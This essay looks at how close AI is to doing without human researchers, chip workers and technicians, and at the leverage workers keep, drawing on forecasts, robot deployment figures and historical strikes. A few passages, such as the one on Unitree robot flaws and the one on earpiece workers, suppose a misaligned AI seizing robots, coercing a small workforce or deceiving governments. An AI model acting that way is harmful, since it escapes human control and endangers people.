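Some of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared it with the company's own past. On the rough arithmetic above, a pace of 2 is about 1.7 times the pace of 1.2 without AI, so both could be right. METR still judged that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

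### Why people feel twelve times faster

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had raised a similar objection to how the company interpreted a staff survey. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people are bad at judging such gains.

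But the employees needn't be very wrong about their own tasks for the company to move only twice as fast. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here *p* is the fraction of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If half the work goes 12 times faster and the other half stays the same, the whole process goes only 1.85 times faster. Even if the first half took no time at all, the whole process would go only twice as fast.

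Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces changes faster than people can read them. A Claude-based reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

That is a good result, since skilled engineers had missed these bugs. It doesn't show what would happen if the engineers stopped reviewing, which depends on how many bugs they catch that Claude misses. If a company removed its human reviewers, the number of merged changes would jump immediately, but the damage might take months to appear. The company would appear to have reached supremacy if output were measured only by merged changes. Cotra avoids part of this problem by measuring progress on benchmarks instead of code, although a benchmark can also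 miss a security hole.

### What agents achieve by themselves

A few experiments have come closer to removing people. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap the work closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

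However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. When agents have a score to aim at, they can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raises it, but much research has no such score.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments and full internet access. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers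 as they would any conference submission.

The human experts rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but gave them up after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found most serious, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

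The engineering went much better. The agents repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They got past every technical obstacle except one, a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, which a person had to patch. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how this part would go, nine had expected the agents to get trapped in errors they couldn't fix.

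One such bug is enough to stop a project that has nobody to call for help. If an agent gets past 99% of obstacles and any failure ends the project, its chance of getting past 200 in a row is only about 13%. Real agents can work around some problems, so this figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it shows how a system could be excellent at nearly everything and still fall short of adequacy.

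Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the problem probably wasn't a quirk of Claude or its software. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The agents' output was poor, but it included a few minor findings that interested the original authors.

### How much judgement does progress need?

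Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the work at a leading AI company resembles their test. The answer strongly affects when a company could do without its engineers. Today's agents may already be able to do much of the work if progress depends mostly on improving known measures by trial and error, but they lack the essential skills if it depends mostly on choosing good questions and abandoning bad ideas.

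Anthropic takes the second view. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and had various models propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the proposals with the human choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

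Those were cases where the person had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, the person's choice was already strong, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. An assistant that catches some of people's mistakes is useful, but to replace those people it would also have to make the decisions they get right.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be fast because, at parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands. On this timeline, humans would stop being useful in AI research in about five years. After reading METR's assessment in November, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. thezvi says that, by naive extrapolation, AI systems are less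 than a year from fully building their own successors. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion. The extrapolation also depends on the assumption that a trend in how fast people work with AI help will lead to AI that needs no people. Research could get several times faster without that happening. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

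### Would the company dismiss them?

Cotra's test removes everyone at once, but employers don't usually cut staff that way. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, of whom 80 mainly write code and 20 decide what to build and check the results. If AI can write the code, dismissing the 80 might reduce output by 5%, but dismissing the last 20 would still stop it entirely. The company could therefore lay off most of its engineers before its AI reached adequacy.

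Companies could also have financial reasons to dismiss their engineers at very different times. Dismissing the whole staff lowers the cost per unit of output if the fraction of output lost is smaller than the staff's share of total costs. An AI developer that spends 20% of its budget on staff and 80% on computing would save a fifth of its costs by firing everyone, but if output fell by a quarter, each unit would cost about 7% more. A software company that spends 80% of its budget on staff could lose half its output and still cut the cost of each unit by 60%. These figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that engineers at ordinary software firms may be at risk sooner than those at AI developers, for whom falling behind competitors could be worse than paying salaries.

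At Anthropic, the change so far shows up in hiring. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires as engineers gave routine tasks to AI. Managers now write more code themselves and make twice as many code changes as before. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of employees' interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. None of this required Anthropic to dismiss anyone, and layoff counts don't include graduates the company never hires.

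A company's statement that it laid people off because of AI is weak evidence that AI can do their work. The company may need the money for computing or may have hired too many people in a boom, and investors would probably rather hear that AI was the reason. Convincing evidence would show AI doing the former employees' tasks for several months, with no drop in quality and no contractors filling in. If the company later advertises the same jobs, it probably overestimated its AI or made the cuts for some other reason.

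AI developers have a stronger motive to do without their engineers for the sake of speed than to save on wages. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without that wait, a session could take a fifth of the time, but the agents would have to guess at answers that people now give them, and some guesses would be wrong. Some of the waiting is also for approvals that are meant to slow the work down.

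Secrecy is another motive for employing fewer engineers. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly because the details might show competitors how to go faster. Engineers know the same details and can take them to another company. They can also resign and criticise their employer in public, as Jacob Coxon did in September when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Having fewer engineers reduces both risks, so a company could have a reason to cut them even while they were still useful.

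Competition adds to both pressures. Anthropic has written that if one laboratory paused alone, the main effect would be to change who was in the lead. The same reasoning applies to a company that keeps engineers as a precaution while its rivals speed up by removing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a company to fall behind, but their argument depends on AI working faster and about as well without people. Until AI can do that, a company that dismisses its engineers will fall behind instead.

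One reason to keep people is responsibility. When Luna recommended a dismissal, people at Andon Labs had to approve it and carry it out. Similarly, someone will have to answer for an AI model that harms its users. This may not require many people. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated checks, and sends about 50 of the most serious to people.

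Rare failures are a better reason to keep a larger staff. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and they feel unnecessary, and others when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". An owner who judged that employee by the good days would see little reason to keep them. The failures suggest the employee was needed but was already losing the knowledge that made them useful.

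Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have never written it down. An engineer may know that a certain warning is harmless, or that a colleague tried the obvious fix two years ago and it made things worse. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate, partly about tacit knowledge, between Cotra, who thinks AI that can sustain itself is nearly imminent, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes it may never arrive. AI agents could learn some of this knowledge by watching engineers and asking them questions, but only while the engineers are still there. People have usually learned it as juniors, by working beside someone who had been there longer, and Anthropic is now hiring fewer juniors.

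## How many people does it take to keep AI running?

An AI company that no longer needed engineers would still need people to run its data centres and power stations, and Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI covers their work too. *Self-sufficient AI*, her January 2026 post, proposes the definition as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term whose meaning people could not agree on. AI systems meet it if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely with no people left, which is roughly adequacy for the whole AI stack.

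To pass the test, AI systems would have to keep their power on, which means not only running power stations, chips and buildings but repairing and eventually replacing them. They would also have to multiply. Planned Obsolescence suggests they could start by making themselves more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually, though, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. In the longer term, they would have to find new raw materials as old ones ran out, and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

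To meet the definition, AI must be able to do the work, and companies must already be using it to do so. If everyone died while people were still maintaining the power stations, an AI system that could have done that work with robots might not manage to build and install them before the grid failed. Cotra thinks this second requirement improves the definition. She expects little delay between AI being able to do the work and companies using it, because an AI company could take over the work of any supplier that was slow to automate. Someone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about what will happen, even if they accept the definition.

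In January she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. By March she had written that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. In his debate with her, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

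Lee's caution comes from years of writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship was delivering lunches with simple wheeled robots. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't think they needed a big technical breakthrough, and suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profit margins held them back. He also mentions Waymo, whose self-driving taxis work but which will need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. These comparisons are reasonable for a robot that climbs telephone poles, but weaker for one inside a chip factory, where it doesn't have to move among the public.

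### From the server hall to the mine

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but she gave no calculation and said she didn't know the real number. She would like someone to map the whole stack, list what people and robots do at each stage, and track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. Published workforce figures don't provide this information. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied the American AI development workforce, but it counts people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, not workers such as data-centre electricians.

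Software already handles much of a data centre's routine operation. It spreads work across thousands of servers and moves it when one fails. People replace broken drives and power supplies, trace faulty cables, fix leaks in the cooling system and maintain the backup generators. Without people, a data centre would lose capacity gradually as machines broke, unless the power or cooling failed and stopped everything at once. A server hall should be easier for robots than most workplaces, since it has flat floors and long rows of nearly identical racks. A robot that could only swap drives would save technicians some visits, but people would still have to repair the robot and reconnect loose cables behind the racks.

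The number of people needed to keep AI running depends heavily on how one counts them, as electricity shows. American data centres used more than 200 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 4.8% of the country's electricity, up from 76 terawatt-hours and 1.9% in 2018, according to *AI for AI* (2026). Those figures include data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose 100,000 people kept the grid running. A count based on data centres' share of electricity would include 4,800 of them. But if the other 95,200 left, the grid would fail and the data centres would lose power, because the same power lines and control rooms serve everyone. The right count for Cotra's test is therefore all 100,000, about 20 times as many.

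A data centre with its own power station would depend less on the public grid, but gas turbines still need a supply of gas and people who can repair them. The law sets a minimum crew for nuclear plants. Solar panels and batteries need fewer workers day to day, but people still have to make and install the replacements.

Construction is likely to increase AI's dependence on people before automation reduces it. *AI for AI* reports that grid operators and utilities in several American regions expect data centres to raise peak demand by 20 to 40% or more over the next decade. Meeting that demand will require new power stations and lines, and for now mostly people build them.

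There is a better headcount for the chip industry, whose core workforce is almost a million people, according to the electronics news site Evertiq (2025). They make chips for cars and washing machines as well as for AI, so the same counting problem arises. If Cotra's guess is roughly right, chip workers make up at most a tenth of the total, and nearly everyone else works elsewhere in the supply chain.

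### What chip workers know

Chip workers are hard to replace, which makes them important despite their small numbers. Chip factories, or fabs, use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced of these machines. The think tank CIRSD describes machines that can build transistors less than 100 atoms thick. One speck of dust can ruin a production run and waste millions of dollars. CIRSD calls Taiwan, where much of this work happens, a single point of failure for the whole field of AI.

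Lee assumes that fabs have already automated most routine tasks. They still need people because machines break down, sometimes in the middle of the night, and only somebody with very specific knowledge can fix them. If he is right, automating more of the production wouldn't reduce the staff in proportion, because even a fab where machines did everything else would need repairers on every shift.

He also thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit. In *The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, dnhkng goes further, arguing that this knowledge is irreplaceable and that even a superintelligence couldn't design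 its way around it.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. AI systems may also become good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment. In the debate she stressed that her forecast assumes companies automate physical work at the same time as software, so the AI would not start from an empty factory.

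Trial and error is slow in chip making, however well the experimenter thinks, because a wafer spends weeks or months in the factory before anyone can tell whether a change worked. But the AI would have some time, since chips already in data centres would go on working for years after the last fab stopped, provided they had power and cooling. It would need to restart production before too many of those chips wore out. Five years might be quick enough, but if restarting took decades, as Lee thinks it might, the AI would probably run out of chips first.

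Lee wasn't sure that automating a fab would be very profitable. A company would save several thousand salaries, but the fab might not run faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that people always mention the shortage of trained workers when the United States tries to bring chip production home. Cotra added that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips, so the profit would come from opening more fabs. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but wondered whether the obstacle to opening them was the physical work or the expertise, which is hard to move out of Taiwan.

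Forecasts of labour shortages support Collier. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* cites a McKinsey estimate that, once all the planned fabs are open, the industry will be short of 100,000 workers in the United States, 100,000 in Europe and more than 200,000 in Asia-Pacific. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* gives a higher US figure for 2030 and warns that the shortage could delay new factories. Fabs therefore have a strong reason to automate and to record what their experienced staff know, even if they have no interest in self-sufficient AI. But the industry also expects to need several hundred thousand more people than it can find.

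### One person at every site

The fabs depend on suppliers, which in turn depend on mines, refineries, ports and lorries. Globaia's online atlas of AI's physical supply chain lists 109 stages and 394 sites in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

Collier doubted that companies would have the same incentive to automate thousands of obscure components as they do to automate chips. Training an AI to run one expensive lithography machine may pay for itself, but training another to run a small factory that makes one type of valve may not. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. Programmers had to automate arithmetic and chess separately, but later a single kind of AI model learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. She thinks physical work will go the same way.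 If she is right, the valve factory can buy the same robots as other factories instead of needing its own research project.

Lee objects that the jobs left to people can't be gathered into one town, because each has to be done on site. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, and robots can do 99% of the work there, a person still has to be at the mine for the remaining 1%. The same is true of logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces.

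A rough calculation, with an invented number of sites, shows what this would mean. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people, before holidays and sickness. The total is:

people = number of sites × posts per site × 4.2

If each of 100,000 sites had one post, and each post took about 4.2 people to staff, the AI stack would need about 420,000 people even if machines did nearly all the work. Better robots would hardly reduce that number until they could do the last task that needed a person at a site, which would eliminate the whole post.

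The result depends heavily on the number of sites and how many can share a crew. If the 394 sites in Globaia's atlas were the only ones, staffing one post at each would take only about 1,650 people. The real stack has far more sites, since every power line and access road needs repairs too. But many sites could share a crew. If one post could cover 100 sites, with people driving out when something broke, 100,000 sites would need 4,200 people. To get down to 1,000 people, each post would have to cover 420 sites. That might work for substations in one region that can wait a day for repairs, but not for mines on different continents or a fab where an hour's delay ruins the wafers.

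### Robots at work today

Factories already use a lot of robots, mostly arms bolted to the floor. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about 66 people per robot. Even in South Korea, which has the highest density, factories employ more than nine people per robot.

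Fixed robot arms are fast and durable, but they can't move around. The remaining work in the AI stack includes climbing, carrying, reaching into awkward spaces and handling unexpected problems in buildings designed for people, which is why much of the debate is about humanoid robots.

Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. The industry federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built roughly 16,000. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, while the headline of Yu (2026), *Humanoid robot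 shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts shipments above 22,000. A Chinese industry group claims more than 40,000 from China alone but didn't disclose how it counted, according to 廖 (2026), *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

Production is growing fast by any of these counts, but they are a poor measure of how much work the robots do. Susanne Bieller, the industry federation's secretary general, said that many of the 2025 robots went to research institutions or to companies that wanted them for collecting training data. Carmakers, who were among the first to try humanoids, typically had from a few to a few dozen in each plant.

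The trials with published results all involve simple, repeated tasks. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid called Figure 02 loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in more than 1,250 hours of work over 11 months, or about one part every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that the robot did the same operation throughout, in an area prepared for it, while the people nearby moved between jobs and dealt with anything unusual. A BMW logistics manager said the robots were still slower than people but improving quickly, according to Clubic's *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles*.

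At a Chinese bearing factory, about a dozen Kuavo robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that over a year the robots handled more than 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98%. One robot could load 60,000 parts in a little over 600 hours at that speed, so the 1,000 hours are probably the robots' combined total. Each robot would then have worked only about 80 hours in the year, which is about two working weeks for a person.

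Robots with a 98% success rate would still need someone close by in a factory, unless they can recover from failures by themselves. One attempt in 50 fails, so a robot that takes 35 to 40 seconds per part would fail about once every half hour. A dozen robots working at once would have a failure every two or three minutes. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* makes a similar calculation for whole factories, where 99% reliability means about five hours of downtime a month. A stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, and at $10,000 a minute, five hours would cost $3 million.

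Speed is a smaller problem than reliability. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. A robot that worked at 40% of a person's pace for 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would do the equivalent of 56 hours of human work a week, more than a full-time employee does. Robots are not yet reliable enough to work such hours routinely. IIoT World reports that the Digit robot at a bearing plant in South Carolina works two four-hour shifts a day inside a plexiglass cage, and that another manufacturer's robots have run continuously for more than 140 hours, just under six days, in a demonstration. The Walker S2 can change its own battery but needs a person to change its hands between tasks.

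The Digit robot costs its user $10 to $25 an hour, compared with about $20 for an entry-level employee. The employee who used to carry those parts now does inspection work, and the robot has not changed the plant's headcount so far.

### Hands, brains and repairs

When Cotra and Lee spoke, both thought humanoid robots weren't very useful, but they disagreed about why. Cotra suspected that the robots' brains were holding them back more than their bodies, as she thought had happened with self-driving cars. Lee thought the bodies were a long way behind. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, whereas robots are better suited to dancing and other large movements, which are hard for people but fairly easy for robots. As Collier remembered it, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots lack even the sensors needed to collect training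 data on touch. Others reply that self-driving cars supplement cameras with radar and lasers, so robots could also use senses that people don't have.

Since then, the evidence on robot hands has shifted towards Cotra's view. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, from December 2026, reports that the best ones now match or surpass human dexterity. It also says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which nobody designed for physical work, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm. Some jobs may not require good hands. Denain and Rivière cite the company Physical Intelligence, which has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers and better software.

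Lee's other objection, about durability, has held up better. He compared a prototype that costs a million dollars and needs repairs after a few days with a human body, which can work for decades and heals when it is cut. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot must go back to the factory, nobody will buy it, however clever it is. Hindustan Times similarly says that doing a task once is far easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and that this is harder still in a dusty factory or outdoors. Robots working in mines or on power lines would face these conditions.

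Repairs also affect how many people AI needs. If a million robots each broke down once a week, and each repair took two hours of human work, repairs would take 2 million hours a week, enough to employ 50,000 people full time. If each robot broke down once a year instead, about 960 people could do the work. Robots might eventually repair each other, but until they can, a more durable robot workforce will need fewer people to maintain it.

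Prices have fallen faster than Lee's example might suggest. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times. That figure doesn't include maintenance. American companies can't import most of these robots, because in late July 2026 the United States banned imports of Chinese mobile robots that weigh over two kilograms, have sensors and navigate by themselves. One reason was a security flaw that could let outsiders control Unitree's robots remotely. A misaligned AI might also use such a flaw to take over robots instead of buying them.

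### How fast could robots multiply?

If humanoids became useful, factories would need time to build them. Denain and Rivière find that the tightest limit on production is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world's current supply of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if they had no other use. They expect this limit to rise. If demand took off at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

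Building robots to replace workers would itself take many workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would require 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, not counting suppliers' employees. Robots could take over some of this work too. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, and assembling a robot from finished parts is a much smaller job than making its motors and chips.

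Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the abilities of a person and a world with 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. The production estimates are a little more optimistic. At a steady 10 million robots a year, the first 100 million would take ten years. If output instead kept doubling every year from that rate, they would take about four years, on top of the three needed to reach 10 million a year.

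Cotra, though, talks about AI needing millions of bodies rather than 100 million. That would be enough for an AI population of reasonable size, and factories could build that many within a few years of a boom. Much of her disagreement with Lee about dates comes from neither of them knowing how much physical work the AI stack involves.

They do agree on some of the evidence that would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots are, and Lee would pay special attention to their cost and how easily owners can repair them. If millions of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands went into use, he would take that as a sign he was wrong, because factories could fit bigger knobs to their machines. If robotics advanced quickly but hardly anyone bought humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. He expects specialised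 robots to do 95 to 99% of a job and people to do the rest, such as unloading a self-driving lorry or fixing a broken robot.

Cotra would be less troubled by a shortage of humanoids, as long as some kind of automation was spreading through the stack. She also thinks AI might skip robots altogether. A very intelligent system could direct people and machines in a biology laboratory to develop tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do, and these might replace much of today's industry. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades. He says aircraft outperform birds in many ways, yet nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Counting robots or chip workers would give little warning of this route, and Cotra finds it hard to set a low upper limit on its probability.

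### People with earpieces

Full self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy. One is an AI population that relies on a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces. The AI would see what they see and tell them what to do, so they would need no training in chip making or electrical work. Millions of robots would do everything else.

Lee agrees that something like this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He imagines an AI model making all the important decisions for a society while people carry out its instructions, although he hopes they wouldn't accept this. But he thinks this arrangement would take tens of millions of people. He points out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

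An unskilled worker taking instructions from an AI through an earpiece wouldn't be as good as a technician. The AI could say which bolt to turn, but the camera wouldn't show how much the bolt was resisting, and an experienced technician can feel when the thread is about to strip. The worker would also have to report whatever the camera missed, as the baristas in Stockholm did when their AI manager ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Still, much physical work consists of carrying, plugging in and looking, and an unskilled worker with good instructions might be able to do that.

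This arrangement would make the people much easier to replace. A thousand lithography engineers might take years to replace, but an AI system could recruit a thousand people almost anywhere to follow instructions. A headcount alone would not show this difference.

The difference between a million people and a thousand matters most if the AI is misaligned. Cotra would want to know whether the AI needed a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep it running. Paying a thousand people $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion, which a large company could afford, while paying a million people the same salary would cost $1 trillion. A million people would also live in many countries, whose governments the AI would have to deceive or defeat separately, and some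 of those people would talk to journalists or the police. If Lee is wrong about the mine in Chile, a thousand people could live in one guarded compound.

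## What leverage do people have while they are needed, and what happens when they are not?

If an AI system couldn't run without a thousand people, they could stop it by refusing to work, even if they lived in a guarded compound where they might be easy to control. Their bargaining power would depend on how badly the system or its owner needed them and how soon either could find other workers. The American sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on these two factors more than sixty years ago.

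Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person, so calling someone powerful means little until one says over whom. His central equation is:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The more one party (B) wants something that another (A) can provide, and the harder it is for B to get it elsewhere, the more B depends on A. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. An engineer who has never threatened to leave may still influence decisions, because her colleagues know what would happen if she left.

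The engineer also depends on her employer for a salary, so the employer can gain leverage when it needs her less or when she needs the job more.

Emerson illustrated this with two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. When a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, that one has an alternative, and the other slowly starts to give way, perhaps without either of them understanding why. An AI model that could do a technician's job would weaken the technician's position in much the same way, even if the employer never used it.

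He also thought that people's standing depended more on being hard to replace than on being important. Physicists, for example, may be more respected than plumbers because there are fewer of them, not because society would miss them more.

### What people can withhold

Workers can withhold all their labour by striking, or they can refuse a single order, as when a soldier won't fire on a crowd but carries on with his other duties. A worker can also resign, which worries an employer most when the worker is good. Emerson pointed out that the members a group values most are often the first to leave, because other groups want them too. Taxpayers can withhold money, and even a government with a large police force relies on most of them to pay without being forced.

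Disclosure is an unusual form of leverage because an employee still has it after being dismissed. The employer depends on her silence, and firing her may make her less willing to stay silent. But her knowledge goes out of date. An engineer who left two years ago can't reveal what the company's AI did last week, and a company with no engineers has fewer people who could learn its secrets.

### Power workers in Northern Ireland, 1974

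In 1974, Northern Ireland had a new government, the Executive, in which unionists and nationalists shared power. The unionists were mostly Protestant and wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, while the nationalists were mostly Catholic. Under the Sunningdale Agreement, the Republic of Ireland would also have a say in the region's affairs. The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant loyalists, called a general strike to stop this.

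Melaugh writes in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* that many people went to work as usual on the first morning of the strike, 15 May. But the strikers had recruited workers at the power stations, who began four-hourly power cuts at 7 a.m. The Irish News reports that several factories, including Rolls-Royce, had closed by lunchtime for lack of electricity. A fairly small group of power workers had sent home people who had not chosen to strike.

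For the first three days, the power workers supplied about half the electricity the region needed, according to *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a press report from the time in Papers Past. By the sixth day, output was about a third of normal. By then the Executive had learned that the Army couldn't run the power stations on its own. Another report in Papers Past mentioned unconfirmed claims that the Army had flown in 300 specialist engineers from West Germany who could take over if necessary.

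On 27 May, the Army took charge of 21 petrol stations. The strikers replied that it would now have to supply everything else, including bread and milk, and that the Ballylumford power station would close at midnight. The next day the head of the Executive, Brian Faulkner, asked the British government to talk to the strikers. When it refused, he and his unionist colleagues resigned, ending the Executive after less than five months. Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible for the region, later implied that taking over the petrol stations had been a political gesture, because the strikers could supply more fuel and electricity than the government could. Gordon Gillespie, who interviewed him, reports this in History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

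The strike needed more than control of the electricity to succeed. Melaugh considers the Protestant community's deep sense of alienation the most important reason for its success, and also lists support in key industries such as power generation and the British government's "shambolic" response. Paramilitary groups kept people from work with roadblocks and threats. Loyalists called other political strikes before and after this one, but most of them achieved little.

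The strike also shows that people with leverage may use it against an elected government. The Northern Ireland Assembly had just voted 44 to 28 against a motion condemning the Sunningdale arrangements, although unionists who opposed them had won 51% of the region's vote in February's general election. Technicians who could shut down an AI system might also use that power for a cause most people opposed.

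### Air traffic controllers in the United States, 1981

On 3 August 1981, nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, although federal law forbade it. They wanted a raise of $10,000 a year, a four-day week and full retirement benefits after 20 years, which together would have cost an estimated $770 million. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 1,650 did, and he dismissed the other 11,350. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, in *More Than a Labor Dispute*, describe strikers who were certain that the airlines couldn't do business without them, and quote one who said, "I thought Reagan was bluffing".

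The air traffic controllers' union had staged slowdowns for years, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had planned for a strike. It relied on about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who hadn't joined the strike and 900 military controllers. According to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*, they restored air traffic to 75% of normal within two days. Traffic soon reached about 80%. Airlines helped by halving their schedules at major airports during peak hours.

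The FAA managed this with far less labour than usual. If all 5,900 stand-ins worked the 60-hour weeks that the strikers complained about, they did the work of 8,850 people on 40-hour weeks. The workforce before the strike was 16,200, according to the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. Even then, the FAA believed it had more controllers than it needed.

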